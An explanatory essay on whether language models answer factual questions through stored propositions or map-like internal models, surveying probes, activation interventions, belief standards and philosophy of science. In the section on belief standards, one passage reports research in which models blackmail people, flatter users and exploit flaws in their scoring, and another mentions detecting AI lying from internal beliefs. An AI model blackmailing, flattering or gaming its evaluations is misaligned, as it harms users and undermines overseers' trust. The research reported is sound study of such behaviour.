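# Do AI systems answer factual questions by representing propositions or structural models?

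## What could lie behind a correct answer?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. People use these networks to look up facts, and the answers are often right. For example, if a user asks whether Lyon is north of Marseille, a current system will output "yes". Researchers disagree about what kind of thing inside the network produces that answer.

The network may represent propositions. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. It is true or false, and people can express the same one in different words or languages, as with "Lyon is north of Marseille" and "Lyon est au nord de Marseille". Or the network may contain a structural model, an internal arrangement whose relations mirror the relations in some domain, much as distances on a road map mirror distances on the ground. The network could derive the answer from this arrangement without storing the statement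 itself. It may also do neither. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a related dispute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks training gives the network a compressed, abstract and usable representation of the world, while critics such as Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University attribute its success to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text.

### Three systems with the same answer

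The possibilities are easier to see in programs far simpler than a language model. Suppose three programmers each build a system that answers questions about cities.

Suppose three programmers each write a program that correctly answers the question "Is Lyon north of Marseille?" The first program uses a list of sentences, including "Lyon is north of Marseille", and outputs "yes" whenever it finds a sentence that matches the question. The second uses a map, stored as a latitude and longitude for each city, and compares Lyon's latitude (about 45.8 degrees) with Marseille's (about 43.3). The third is a phrase counter, which has tallied which words tend to follow which in a large collection of text. It outputs "yes" because "yes" has followed more often than "no" when "Lyon", "north of" and "Marseille" stand close together in a question. It stores neither a sentence stating the fact nor a position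 for either city.

All three are right about Lyon, and all three could be right about many other cities too. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make the same point with tic-tac-toe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* A programmer could write a table that pairs every sequence of moves with the resulting board. Its predictions would be perfect, but it would be unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two neural networks with identical behaviour may run radically different computations, one relying on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts.

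Asking more questions helps somewhat. A map of 1,000 cities needs 2,000 numbers, whereas a list of every ordered pair of those cities needs 999,000 entries, so a small system that gets all the pairs right is probably not a plain list. Similarly, a geography exam is informative about a pupil because we know roughly how much a pupil can memorise. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, argue that such assumptions may fail for language models, which can match human scores by quite different means. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and its training text may well include the exam.

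Behaviour can still be useful evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object to setting the study of behaviour against that of mechanisms, because particular algorithms leave signatures in how a system handles edge cases and how it fails.

### What depends on the difference

The systems make different kinds of errors. One wrong entry in the list produces one wrong answer, which may contradict another of the list's answers. For example, the answer might be no to whether Lyon is north of Marseille but yes to whether Marseille is south of Lyon. If someone mistypes Lyon's latitude on the map as 42.8, the program will place Lyon south of Marseille, Toulouse, Montpellier and Nice. These mistakes are consistent with one another, and anyone who knew about the typing error could have predicted them. The phrase counter's mistakes follow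 the wording of texts. Rome is about a degree of latitude north of New York City, but texts about Rome often mention heat and the Mediterranean, while texts about New York often mention snow. A phrase counter could easily get that pair wrong, and rewording the question might reverse its answer.

The three also differ in how easily the owner can correct them. On the map, she changes one number and every answer that depends on it changes too. On the list, she has to find each affected sentence, including the ones that put the fact the other way round. The phrase counter has no obvious place to make the change, so she may have to feed it more text without knowing whether that will work. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus, a critic of language models, draws a similar contrast with ordinary software. Video game programmers build explicit records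 of where each character is and what the character carries, and Marcus thinks language models suffer for trying to do without such records. Whether they actually lack anything that plays this role is an empirical question.

The difference between the list and the map also bears on the question of what a system believes. The list has an item for the proposition that Lyon is north of Marseille, and the map doesn't, though it seems odd to deny that the map held this information before anybody asked. This matters for attempts to catch AI systems lying by comparing their output with what they internally "believe", because researchers have to know what sort of thing to look for. Williams and colleagues note that a representation inside a network might stand for an object, a property, a relation or an entire fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and that the usual talk of "features"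 blurs this distinction. They also relay an argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a state carrying information counts as a belief only if the system uses it, so that it drives behaviour appropriate to its content.

A language model could work like a list on some questions and like a map or a phrase counter on others. For example, it might store capitals as separate facts and latitudes as positions. Li and colleagues think many networks may combine an internal model of their domain with miscellaneous rules of thumb. If so, the internal model would explain only part of what the network does.

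### Four senses of "model"

Arguments on this subject often go wrong because the word "model" has several senses. In machine learning, a model is a trained network, and the full phrase "language model" distinguishes that sense from the others.

Logicians use "model" in a different sense. They call a set of objects, together with the relations that hold among them, a structure. In the usual definition, given by Lloyd (1998) in *Models*, a model of a theory is a structure that makes all of the theory's sentences true. For example, a structure could consist of two objects, Lyon and Marseille, and the relation "north of", which holds from Lyon to Marseille but not the other way. That structure is a model of the one-sentence theory "Lyon is north of Marseille". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* describes model theory, in its broader sense, as the study of how such structures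 interpret any language, formal or natural.

A scientist's model usually represents a selected part of the world, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls the "target system". The entry distinguishes this from interpreting the laws and axioms of a theory, but allows that one model may do both. A scale model of the Rhône valley has the valley as its target and can misrepresent it, whereas a logician's structure need not have a target.

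The fourth sense, the one in dispute here, is an internal stand-in for a domain. Quanta Magazine compares it to a computational snow globe. Researchers call the stand-in a world model when it is a structural model of entities and processes in the world and the system uses it to predict or act. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reports that some authors treat a world model mainly as a tool for understanding, which lays out the entities and relations in the present situation, while others treat it as a tool for prediction and judge it by how well it simulates future states. Engineers also use the term for whole networks that simulate an environment. Li and colleagues remark that such a network does not necessarily contain a world model in their sense, which is roughly an internal state from which some simple function recovers a simplified state of the world.

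### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Is Lyon north of Marseille?" might become seven tokens, with "Marseille" split in two. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that may have thousands of entries. A vector defines a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A property such as latitude could then correspond to a direction in that space, with more northerly cities further along it.

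The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At the question mark, for example, each of the layer's attention heads scores that token and every token before it, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and draws in information from those positions in those proportions. The second, the feed-forward part, works on each position separately. It typically expands the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the original size. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), the feed-forward parts contain about two-thirds of a network's learned numbers, which makes them a natural place to look for stored facts.

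Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something and adds it on. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified, the vector for a given token after layer *l* is

h(*l*) = h(*l* − 1) + a(*l*) + f(*l*)

where a(*l*) is the output of attention and f(*l*) the output of the feed-forward part. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. There is one at every token position, and all the layers read from it and add to it, so that what an early layer contributes can remain available much later. After the last layer the network converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If all has gone well, "Yes" comes out near the top.

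In a language model of this kind, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The residual stream at "Lyon" therefore cannot contain anything about "Marseille", which comes later in the question, so any comparison between the two cities has to happen at "Marseille" or later.

A fact could be in a network's weights or in its activations. Weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the network computes for a given input. Whatever the network retains about Lyon between conversations must be in the weights. A fact that a user has just made up and typed in exists only in the activations, and the same may be true of an arrangement that relates Lyon to Marseille to answer a single question.

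### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property from a network's activations. To look for latitude, she might run several hundred city names through the network and record the residual stream, h, for each one at a chosen layer. She then finds the vector w and number b that bring w·h + b as close as possible to the cities' true latitudes, and tests the formula on cities she left out. If it predicts their latitudes well, the activations carry information about latitude that a simple weighted sum can extract.

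A network may not use all the information that can be decoded from its activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right apparatus, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but that is no reason to think the pond represents the word. Similarly, one part of a network's activations can contain information while the later layers draw only on another part.

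Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough model of geography, as Li and colleagues observe, and a weighted sum can extract it. A researcher could therefore fit a probe to the phrase counter's tallies, recover approximate latitudes and conclude that she had found a map, even though the program has never compared two latitudes.

There is also a risk that the probe does the work itself. Neuroscientists have a name for this, "decoding from the retina". Even if a sufficiently powerful decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, as *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains, the retina need not be what recognises them. One safeguard is to keep probes simple. Another is the control task, which Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report. The researcher assigns labels at random, trains the same kind of probe on those, and subtracts:

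selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels

If the probe scores well on both, it may be succeeding mainly because it can memorise. A probe can also fail when the information is present, if the information is in a form too complicated for it to extract.

Researchers test whether the network uses what a probe has found by intervening, which means changing some activations or weights and observing what the network then does. The researcher could take the activations for "Lyon", shift them along the direction w until the latitude probe gives 40 degrees, and let the remaining layers run as normal. If the answer changes to "no", that is evidence that latitude, as the probe found it, plays a part in the answer. The evidence is stronger if the network's answers also place Lyon south of Toulouse and Nice but still give the same population for it. She could instead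 remove the activations' component along w and check whether answers about north and south get worse.

A widely used variant, activation patching, doesn't require a probe. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs the network on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations. She then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", but replaces one component's activations with the saved ones. If the network now outputs "Paris", that component carries information that causally affects the answer. By repeating the swap across many components, researchers try to identify a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour.

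Interventions also have limits. Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged answer does not prove that the deleted information was unused, because networks often hold the same information in several places, and that an answer may change because the intervention disturbed several things at once. Even without these problems, a result can leave open what kind of information the researcher moved. The component she patched in from the France run might carry the whole fact that Paris is the capital of France, or only the identity of the country, which later layers use to retrieve the capital. The network would output "Paris" in both cases.

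## What is it to represent a proposition?

Whether the component in that example represented a whole fact depends partly on what it takes to represent one. Philosophers have mostly approached this question through the study of knowledge. *What is Knowledge?* (Zagzebski, 1999) describes knowledge as a state of "cognitive contact with reality". Knowing Roger is knowledge by acquaintance, which comes from experience of Roger himself. Knowing that Roger is a philosopher is propositional knowledge, in which the contact with reality comes through a true proposition about him.

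The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* explains that Bertrand Russell, who drew the distinction, defined acquaintance as direct awareness without inference or any knowledge of truths. He thought all propositional knowledge depended on it. Kriegel's *Knowledge-by-Acquaintance First* is sympathetic to this view but reports that virtually nobody has defended it since Russell. Most philosophers have concentrated on propositional knowledge, partly because people can pass it on by talking. Zagzebski also mentions a common assumption that propositions are the main form in which the human mind can understand reality. Anyone who thinks a system could know geography by containing a map might question that assumption.

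On the usual account, a person knows that Lyon is north of Marseille only if it is true, she believes it, and she has a good basis for believing it. Believing a proposition means taking it to be true. Requiring a good basis rules out lucky guesses, but philosophers disagree about what else it involves. Traditionally they required good reasons, whereas reliabilists require that the belief come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Good reasons don't seem to be enough. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. According to a summary of her chapter, Zagzebski proposes that knowledge is an act of intellectual virtue.

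If we apply this account to a language model, the truth of the answer about Lyon depends on geography, and whether the answer has a good basis depends heavily on training. Belief is the condition that requires the network to have an internal state of taking the proposition to be true.

### Structured propositions and possible worlds

What researchers should look for depends on what propositions are. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes one standard view, on which a proposition is a structured whole composed of concepts. On this view, the proposition that Lyon is north of Marseille has the concepts *Lyon*, *north of* and *Marseille* as parts, in a particular arrangement. Swapping the two cities gives a different proposition with the same parts.

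The main alternative uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. On this view, the proposition is the set of worlds in which Lyon is north of Marseille. Believing it means ruling out the other worlds. "Marseille is south of Lyon" is true in exactly the same worlds, so it expresses the same proposition. On the structured view, it arguably expresses a different one because it involves the concept *south of*.

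"2 + 2 = 4" and "there is no largest prime number" are both true in every possible world, so on the possible-worlds view they should express the same proposition. But a child can believe that 2 + 2 = 4 without having any opinion about primes. The structured view avoids this problem, but it would require a network to have something corresponding to each concept and some way of combining them. The possible-worlds view requires only a state that separates the worlds where the proposition is true from the rest, and a map could do that. Chalmers accepts map-like representations as attitudes to propositions in a generalised sense.

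### Propositional modularity

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) asked whether a neural network could have beliefs as people ordinarily understand them. They argued that this ordinary understanding implies "propositional modularity", the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that help cause other beliefs and behaviour.

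Beliefs are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose them one at a time. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs are semantically interpretable if each has a content that supports generalisations. For example, people who believe that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and who then learn that there is snow, typically come to believe that the train will be late.

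The causal condition requires a fact about which belief led to a particular inference, even when another belief could have led to it. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either of these last two beliefs would let him infer that the butler is lying. On the commonsense view, he may have used only one of them, and the other may have played no part on this occasion.

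Some older theories of memory represent each proposition separately. In the semantic networks that psychologists drew in the 1970s, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A researcher can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else.

Ramsey and colleagues contrasted this with a small neural network, Network A, which had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They wrote each of 16 propositions as a string of 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. Ten were true, such as "dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "fish have legs". They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training. The first may have been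 easy, since the code for "legs" differs from the code for "fleas" by only two digits, and the network had learned that cats have fleas.

Network A stores information about dogs and fur, but many of its 73 weights and biases are involved whenever it evaluates a proposition, and the same ones help to store many different propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition caused a given answer. They then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and nobody could identify any one of those differences as the belief that fish have eggs.

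Their conclusion was conditional. If human memory works like Network A, and the network is a theory of memory itself rather than of the brain hardware underneath, then people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. They took no position on whether human memory does work like that. They could therefore answer critics who said that such networks were toys, or couldn't learn facts one at a time as Henry can. If the critics are right, the condition is false, but that doesn't refute the conditional claim.

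A better objection is that the propositions might have separate encodings that are hard to see. A word processor may scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, but someone who understands the system can still erase that sentence and leave the others untouched. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a code in their networks would seriously undermine the argument, but they saw no reason to expect one. Researchers could now use the interventions described earlier to search for a change to the weights that reverses the answer on "dogs have fur" and preserves all the others.

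Other critics proposed that the belief is the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the network receives the proposition. Ramsey and colleagues replied that this pattern disappears with the next input, whereas beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although you may not have thought about it until now. The critics' fallback was that the belief is the lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But in Network A these dispositions depend on many of the same weights, so it is hard to see how one could be active in an inference while another is idle, as can happen with Clouseau's beliefs.

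I think the argument works best as a description of one kind of belief. A list of sentences satisfies propositional modularity, but a map of coordinates does not, because moving Lyon changes its relation to every other city. Chalmers denies that a system needs an architecture built around beliefs and desires to have them. If he is right, we could learn from a failure of modularity how a network stores information, but we could not conclude that it has no beliefs.

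### The generality constraint

A list can be fully modular and still represent propositions only in a thin sense. The first program in the example about cities matches whole sentences, so it could contain "Lyon is north of Marseille" but be unable to do anything with "Marseille is north of Lyon" or any other sentence about Lyon.

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition that excludes such cases. According to his generality constraint, if someone can think that *a* is *F* and has the concept of being *G*, she can think that *a* is *G*. Likewise, if she can think about *b*, she can think that *b* is *F*. A person who can think that Lyon is old and that Marseille is large can therefore think that Lyon is large and that Marseille is old. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that a number is thirsty.

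The constraint requires that a thinker be able to entertain the new combinations, not that she believe them. To apply it to a network, one could test whether the same internal state for Lyon contributes to answers about its latitude, age and population, and whether the network can handle pairings absent from its training. Network A's success with "cats have legs" is a very modest example, because its designers had supplied separate codes for the animals and the properties, so it didn't have to learn those parts.

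If an AI system passed the test, that would be evidence that it doesn't rely on a list of unanalysed sentences. It would be much weaker evidence that the system doesn't use a map, since a map of coordinates can also place any city at any latitude.

### Four standards for belief

A system could entertain a proposition without believing it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would make an internal state of a language model belief-like. They look for a state that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a degree of confidence, and that the network then uses to produce its output.

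With people, there are ways to find out how confident someone is without opening her head. Suppose she announces probability *x* that it will rain, and we pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. If her actual degree of belief is *p*, the payment she expects is

*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *x*²]

which is highest when *x* = *p*. At 70% confidence she expects 79 cents if she is honest and only 70 cents if she claims to be certain. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear that it would care about it. However, researchers can inspect and alter everything inside the network, so Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking there. They offer four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

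**Accuracy.** The answers a researcher decodes from the representation should mostly be correct on questions that the network ought to get right. Researchers attribute beliefs to a network to explain its success, and states that track truth badly can't explain it. But the test needs questions with settled answers, and on such questions truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. A probe may have found one of those properties instead. Herrmann and Levinstein cite their own earlier finding that the accuracy of one set of probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences.

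**Coherence.** The representation should roughly obey logic and probability theory. If it assigns 0.9 to "Paris is in France", it should assign about 0.1 to "Paris is not in France", and it should not give a conjunction a higher value than either of its parts. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its value, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, they can check that the values for "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" add up to about 1. But a representation can be coherent without being a belief. A representation of what is true in some other possible world would also pass these tests, because those truths are as consistent as the truths about our world.

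Evidence on how coherent language models are is mixed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, found that larger language models passed consistency checks more often. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to decode probabilities and found little exact coherence by its formal standard. These results are compatible because a model's answers can be consistent on most questions while the underlying probabilities violate the axioms, and because probes read those probabilities imperfectly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sets out a purely behavioural test. Researchers give a language model many different prompts about each case, such as a patient who may have chronic kidney disease, and check whether a single number per case is enough to reconstruct all the responses. If it is, the model acts as if it had a degree of belief,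 though the test doesn't locate that belief in the network.

**Uniformity** requires that the same representation, decoded in the same way, work across subjects. A probe fails this requirement if it reads truth correctly for comparisons of numbers but not for locations of cities. So does a direction in activation space that means "true" for one subject and "false" for another. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the requirement as pragmatic. A network that tracked truth differently for each topic might have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't read them on questions whose answers they didn't already know. A state irrelevant to truth could easily be uniform too, such as one that registered sentence length equally well for arithmetic and geography.

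The network should **use** the representation as one would use a belief. In a hypothetical example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a user is going out in the rain and can bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A language model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then shifts the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model recommends the newspaper instead. That would be evidence that the model uses the representation, and it would rule out the possibility that a probe can extract the information but the model ignores it.

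This standard is hard to apply because the effects of a belief also depend on goals. True beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar, but the two will say different things. States other than beliefs can also affect behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four standards to representations of emotion inside language models. Intervening on these representations changes how often the models blackmail people, flatter users or exploit flaws in how they are scored, which is good evidence that the models use them. But accuracy has no direct analogue here, because these states are not right or wrong about a fact in the way a belief is.

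### Chalmers's programme

Belief is only one attitude a system might have to a proposition. Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of all such attitudes, including goals, degrees of confidence and suppositions, and he calls this propositional interpretability. Much existing work identifies concepts instead. In 2024, for example, Anthropic researchers used a second network to break down the activations of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet into features. There were 34 million possible features, of which about 100 were active at any one time. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

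A list of active concepts doesn't specify a proposition. Chalmers points out that if *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Adding *not* to the list wouldn't settle which, because the negation might apply to another part of the thought. Even if researchers knew the whole proposition, they would still need to know the system's attitude toward it, such as whether it believes a war has started or has the goal of starting one.

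There is a simple mathematical version of the problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises an assumption behind much interpretability research, that a network's hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The order in which vectors are added doesn't affect their sum. If h were only the sum of the vectors for *Lyon*, *north of* and *Marseille*, it would be the same for "Lyon is north of Marseille" and "Marseille is north of Lyon". To represent either proposition, the network also needs some way to record which city is said to be north of the other.

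Chalmers also distinguishes stored attitudes from active ones. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and a network would store such a belief in its weights. A judgement that someone is making now corresponds to a network's activations. This distinction partly answers the point about kangaroos. Patterns of activity are too brief to be lasting beliefs, but they could well be judgements that the weights dispose the network to make. The distinction doesn't provide the separate, independently active states that Ramsey and colleagues wanted.

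The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, in which one system records another's attitudes over time. His sample log for a chess program lists, in order, the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, since anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, which would make the log endless. Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, or only the most significant ones. He would also like the log to show which attitudes were the reasons for others, as the Clouseau case requires.

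He expects this to take decades. Ordinary probes detect only the propositions somebody thought to look for. A language model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it is often an inaccurate account of the process that produced the answer.

To write such a log, researchers need a principle for determining which proposition a state represents. Chalmers finds two main ideas in philosophical theories of mental content. According to the information condition, a state represents whatever it correlates with in the relevant circumstances, which for a network might be those of its training. For example, certain neurons represent edges because they fire when edges are present. According to the use condition, a state represents something if it drives processing and behaviour directed at that thing. Probes mainly test the information condition, while interventions mainly test the use condition.

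Neither information nor use seems to be enough on its own. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. It also has trouble distinguishing a fact from its close correlates. A state that is active when Lyon is further north than another city may be equally active when most texts say that it is. Use can help with abstract concepts, but it often leaves several interpretations open, as with the honest speaker and the liar. Many theories therefore combine the two conditions.

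Chalmers sets a low threshold for a generalised attitude. He thinks a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This low threshold lets researchers avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds, but it also means that finding such an attitude in a language model would be unsurprising. Distinguishing a belief about Lyon from a mere response to the word "Lyon" depends mostly on the more demanding standards.

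Even those standards apply most naturally while the network is processing a sentence. A network could store only latitudes in its weights, compare those of Lyon and Marseille when a user asks about the two cities, and then mark the resulting statement as true in its activations. That mark might be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used to produce the answer. The network would then have judged a proposition that it had never stored as a separate item. Chalmers could still say that it believed the proposition beforehand, because it was disposed to make that judgement, while Ramsey and colleagues would say that such a disposition is the wrong kind of state to be a belief.

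## How do models differ from statements as knowledge?

A map of latitudes determines which statements about north and south are correct, even though it contains no statements itself. Logicians have an exact account of how this works, which goes back to Alfred Tarski.

### Four cities and four numbers

The objects in a logician's structure make up its domain. Suppose the domain contains Lille, Paris, Lyon and Marseille, and the relation is "north of". Logicians identify the relation with the set of ordered pairs for which it holds. Here there are six:

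(Lille, Paris), (Lille, Lyon), (Lille, Marseille), (Paris, Lyon), (Paris, Marseille), (Lyon, Marseille)

Checking a sentence against this structure requires an interpretation, which assigns an object to each name and a set of pairs to the phrase "is north of". "Lyon is north of Marseille" is true in the structure because (Lyon, Marseille) is one of the six pairs. "Marseille is north of Paris" is false because (Marseille, Paris) isn't. "A and B" is true if both parts are, and "not A" is true if A is false. "Every city is north of some city" would be true if each of the four cities came first in at least one pair, but Marseille never does, so the sentence is false. When a sentence is true in a structure, logicians say that the structure satisfies it.

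Now consider a second structure. Its domain contains the numbers 50.6, 48.9, 45.8 and 43.3, which are the latitudes of the four cities in the same order, and its relation is "greater than". If we pair each city *x* with its latitude *h*(*x*), then for any two cities

*x* is north of *y* if and only if *h*(*x*) > *h*(*y*)

For example, Lyon is north of Marseille, and 45.8 is greater than 43.3. The rule holds for all 16 ordered pairs, including the four that pair a city with itself. A one-to-one pairing that passes this test is an isomorphism, the strictest kind of structure-preserving mapping. If we reinterpret each city's name as a name for its number, and "is north of" as "is greater than", every sentence keeps its truth value. "Marseille is north of Paris" is false, and it becomes "43.3 is greater than 48.9", which is also false. This is why a program can answer questions about cities by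 comparing numbers.

An embedding is an isomorphism onto part of a larger structure. For instance, the four cities embed in a table of latitudes for 1,000 cities.

A mapping can preserve one relation and lose another. If we number the cities 4, 3, 2 and 1 from north to south, the numbers preserve "north of". But Paris is closer in latitude to Lille (1.7 degrees) than to Lyon (3.1 degrees), and the ranks make these gaps equal. Anyone who claims that a network mirrors a domain therefore has to specify which relations it mirrors, especially since some matching relation almost always exists, as the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in his objection to Bertrand Russell.

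A single sentence leaves many more possibilities open than a structure does. Four cities can be ordered from north to south in 24 ways, and "Lyon is north of Marseille" is true in 12 of them. Adding "Paris is north of Lyon" leaves four, and adding "Lille is north of Paris" leaves one. The order of the other three pairs follows from these sentences and the rule that if A is north of B and B is north of C, then A is north of C. The three sentences contain the same information about order as a structure that stores each city's latitude, but answering a question from the sentences may take a deduction, while answering it from the latitudes takes one comparison.

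### Are scientific theories sets of sentences?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about which of these two forms a theory takes. On the statement view, also called the syntactic view, a theory consists of a set of sentences and everything that follows from them by deduction. Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel developed the best-known version. As Lutz explains in *What Was the Syntax-Semantics Debate in the Philosophy of Science About?* (2015), they separated a theory's own terms from terms for observable things and connected the two with sentences called correspondence rules. One such rule might link the temperature of a gas to a thermometer reading.

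Critics thought this tied theories too closely to their wording. Frederick Suppe argued that wave mechanics and matrix mechanics are formulations of the same quantum theory, although their sentences differ. On the semantic view, which Patrick Suppes, Bas van Fraassen and Ronald Giere developed in different forms, a theory is a family of models, and sentences are just a way to describe it. In van Fraassen's early version, the state of a classical particle is a point in a six-dimensional space, with three numbers for its position and three for its momentum. The theory's laws determine which paths through that space are possible.

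Someone has to connect a family of mathematical structures to the world before it is about anything. The most demanding connection is isomorphism. On that account, believing general relativity means believing that spacetime has exactly the structure of one of the theory's models. Van Fraassen thinks only mathematical objects can be isomorphic to each other, and he asks for less. He counts a theory as empirically adequate if the structures that describe our observations embed in one of its models in the right way. Giere requires only that a model be similar to its target in certain respects.

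### When are two theories the same?

Halvorson (2011), in *What scientific theories could not be*, argued that families of models give the wrong answer to this question, in both directions.

This example is adapted from Lutz's shortened version of one by Halvorson. According to one theory, there is exactly one city. A second theory adds that if the city is old, it is large. The first theory allows four cases: the city is old and large, neither, only old, or only large. The second rules out a city that is only old, so the theories differ. But the semantic view was meant to free theories from language, so suppose we remove the words "old" and "large". A city that is only old now looks the same as one that is only large, because each is one object with one of two properties. Every model of the first theory then matches a model of the second, and we can no longer tell the theories apart by their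 models.

The opposite mistake is to treat equivalent theories as different. Mathematicians can state the theory of groups using only an operation, such as addition, or using the operation together with an identity element (zero, for addition) and inverses (such as −5 for 5). The two versions are equivalent because the identity and inverses can be defined from the operation. Zero, for example, is the number that leaves every number unchanged when added to it. But the two versions have different families of models, because a model of the first has two components, a set and an operation, while a model of the second has four. Similarly, adding "south of" to the theory of the four cities, which used "north of", would change its models but give an equivalent theory.

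Halvorson's most striking case compares two theories with no axioms, one with a single two-place relation and the other with a single three-place relation. They are equivalent in the sense that each can define the other's vocabulary. But under any translation between them, some of the paired models contain different numbers of objects and so cannot be isomorphic. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that believing a theory means believing that the world is isomorphic to one of its models, because what they believe would depend on which version they chose. Lutz replies that they could accept the models of any equivalent version.

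Clark Glymour proposed keeping the labels that structures have in standard logic. The property called "old" in one structure then corresponds to the property called "old" in another, so the example of the single city no longer works. He also proposed treating two theories as the same when suitable definitions convert the models of one into models of the other, which deals with the example of groups. Halvorson (2013), in *The semantic view, if plausible, is syntactic*, countered that this repair turns the semantic view into its rival, the syntactic view, and that the repaired view can't do the philosophical work that the language-free one was supposed to do. Van Fraassen objected that Halvorson had ignored how theories represent the world. In response, Lutz found that Halvorson's examples still worked after claims about representation were added to them.

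Lutz also found a way to block the single-city example without words. We can put the properties in a fixed order, so that the first property in one structure corresponds to the first in another. But he points out that "first" and "second" then serve the same purpose as "old" and "large". The mathematics is identical whether or not we call them symbols. He concludes that the whole dispute concerned "a distinction that marks no difference".

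A program that stores the latitudes 50.6, 48.9, 45.8 and 43.3 cannot work out from those numbers alone whether Lyon is north of Marseille. It also needs something that links the word "Lyon" to the third number and "north of" to "greater than". Researchers who find a map inside a language model have therefore found only part of what produces the model's answers.

Lutz's conclusion is about what two kinds of formal description can express, so the search still has a point. A list and a map that give the same answer to every question can differ in how a machine stores them and in what happens when one entry is wrong.

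### What an ideal pendulum teaches

According to the account of propositional knowledge in the previous section, a true proposition puts the knower in contact with reality. A structure is neither true nor false, but a claim that it matches a target can be either. In science, such claims are often false if taken strictly.

The pendulum in a physics textbook is a point mass on a weightless string, which swings through a very small angle without friction. The time it takes to swing across and back is

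T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a one-metre string this is about 2.01 seconds. The equation is true of the ideal pendulum and, strictly speaking, of no real one. Even without friction, a pendulum that swings 20 degrees to each side takes about 0.8% longer than the formula predicts, and a clock built without correcting for this would lose about 11 minutes a day. But a student who learns the formula finds out a good deal about real pendulums. For example, making the string four times as long doubles the period, and changing the weight of the bob makes almost no difference.

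Such cases are common. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, mention that the best geocentric models predicted the planets' motions to several significant figures even though they placed the Earth at the centre. They also repeat the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's point that Newton's first law is not true of any actual system, because some external force acts on every body.

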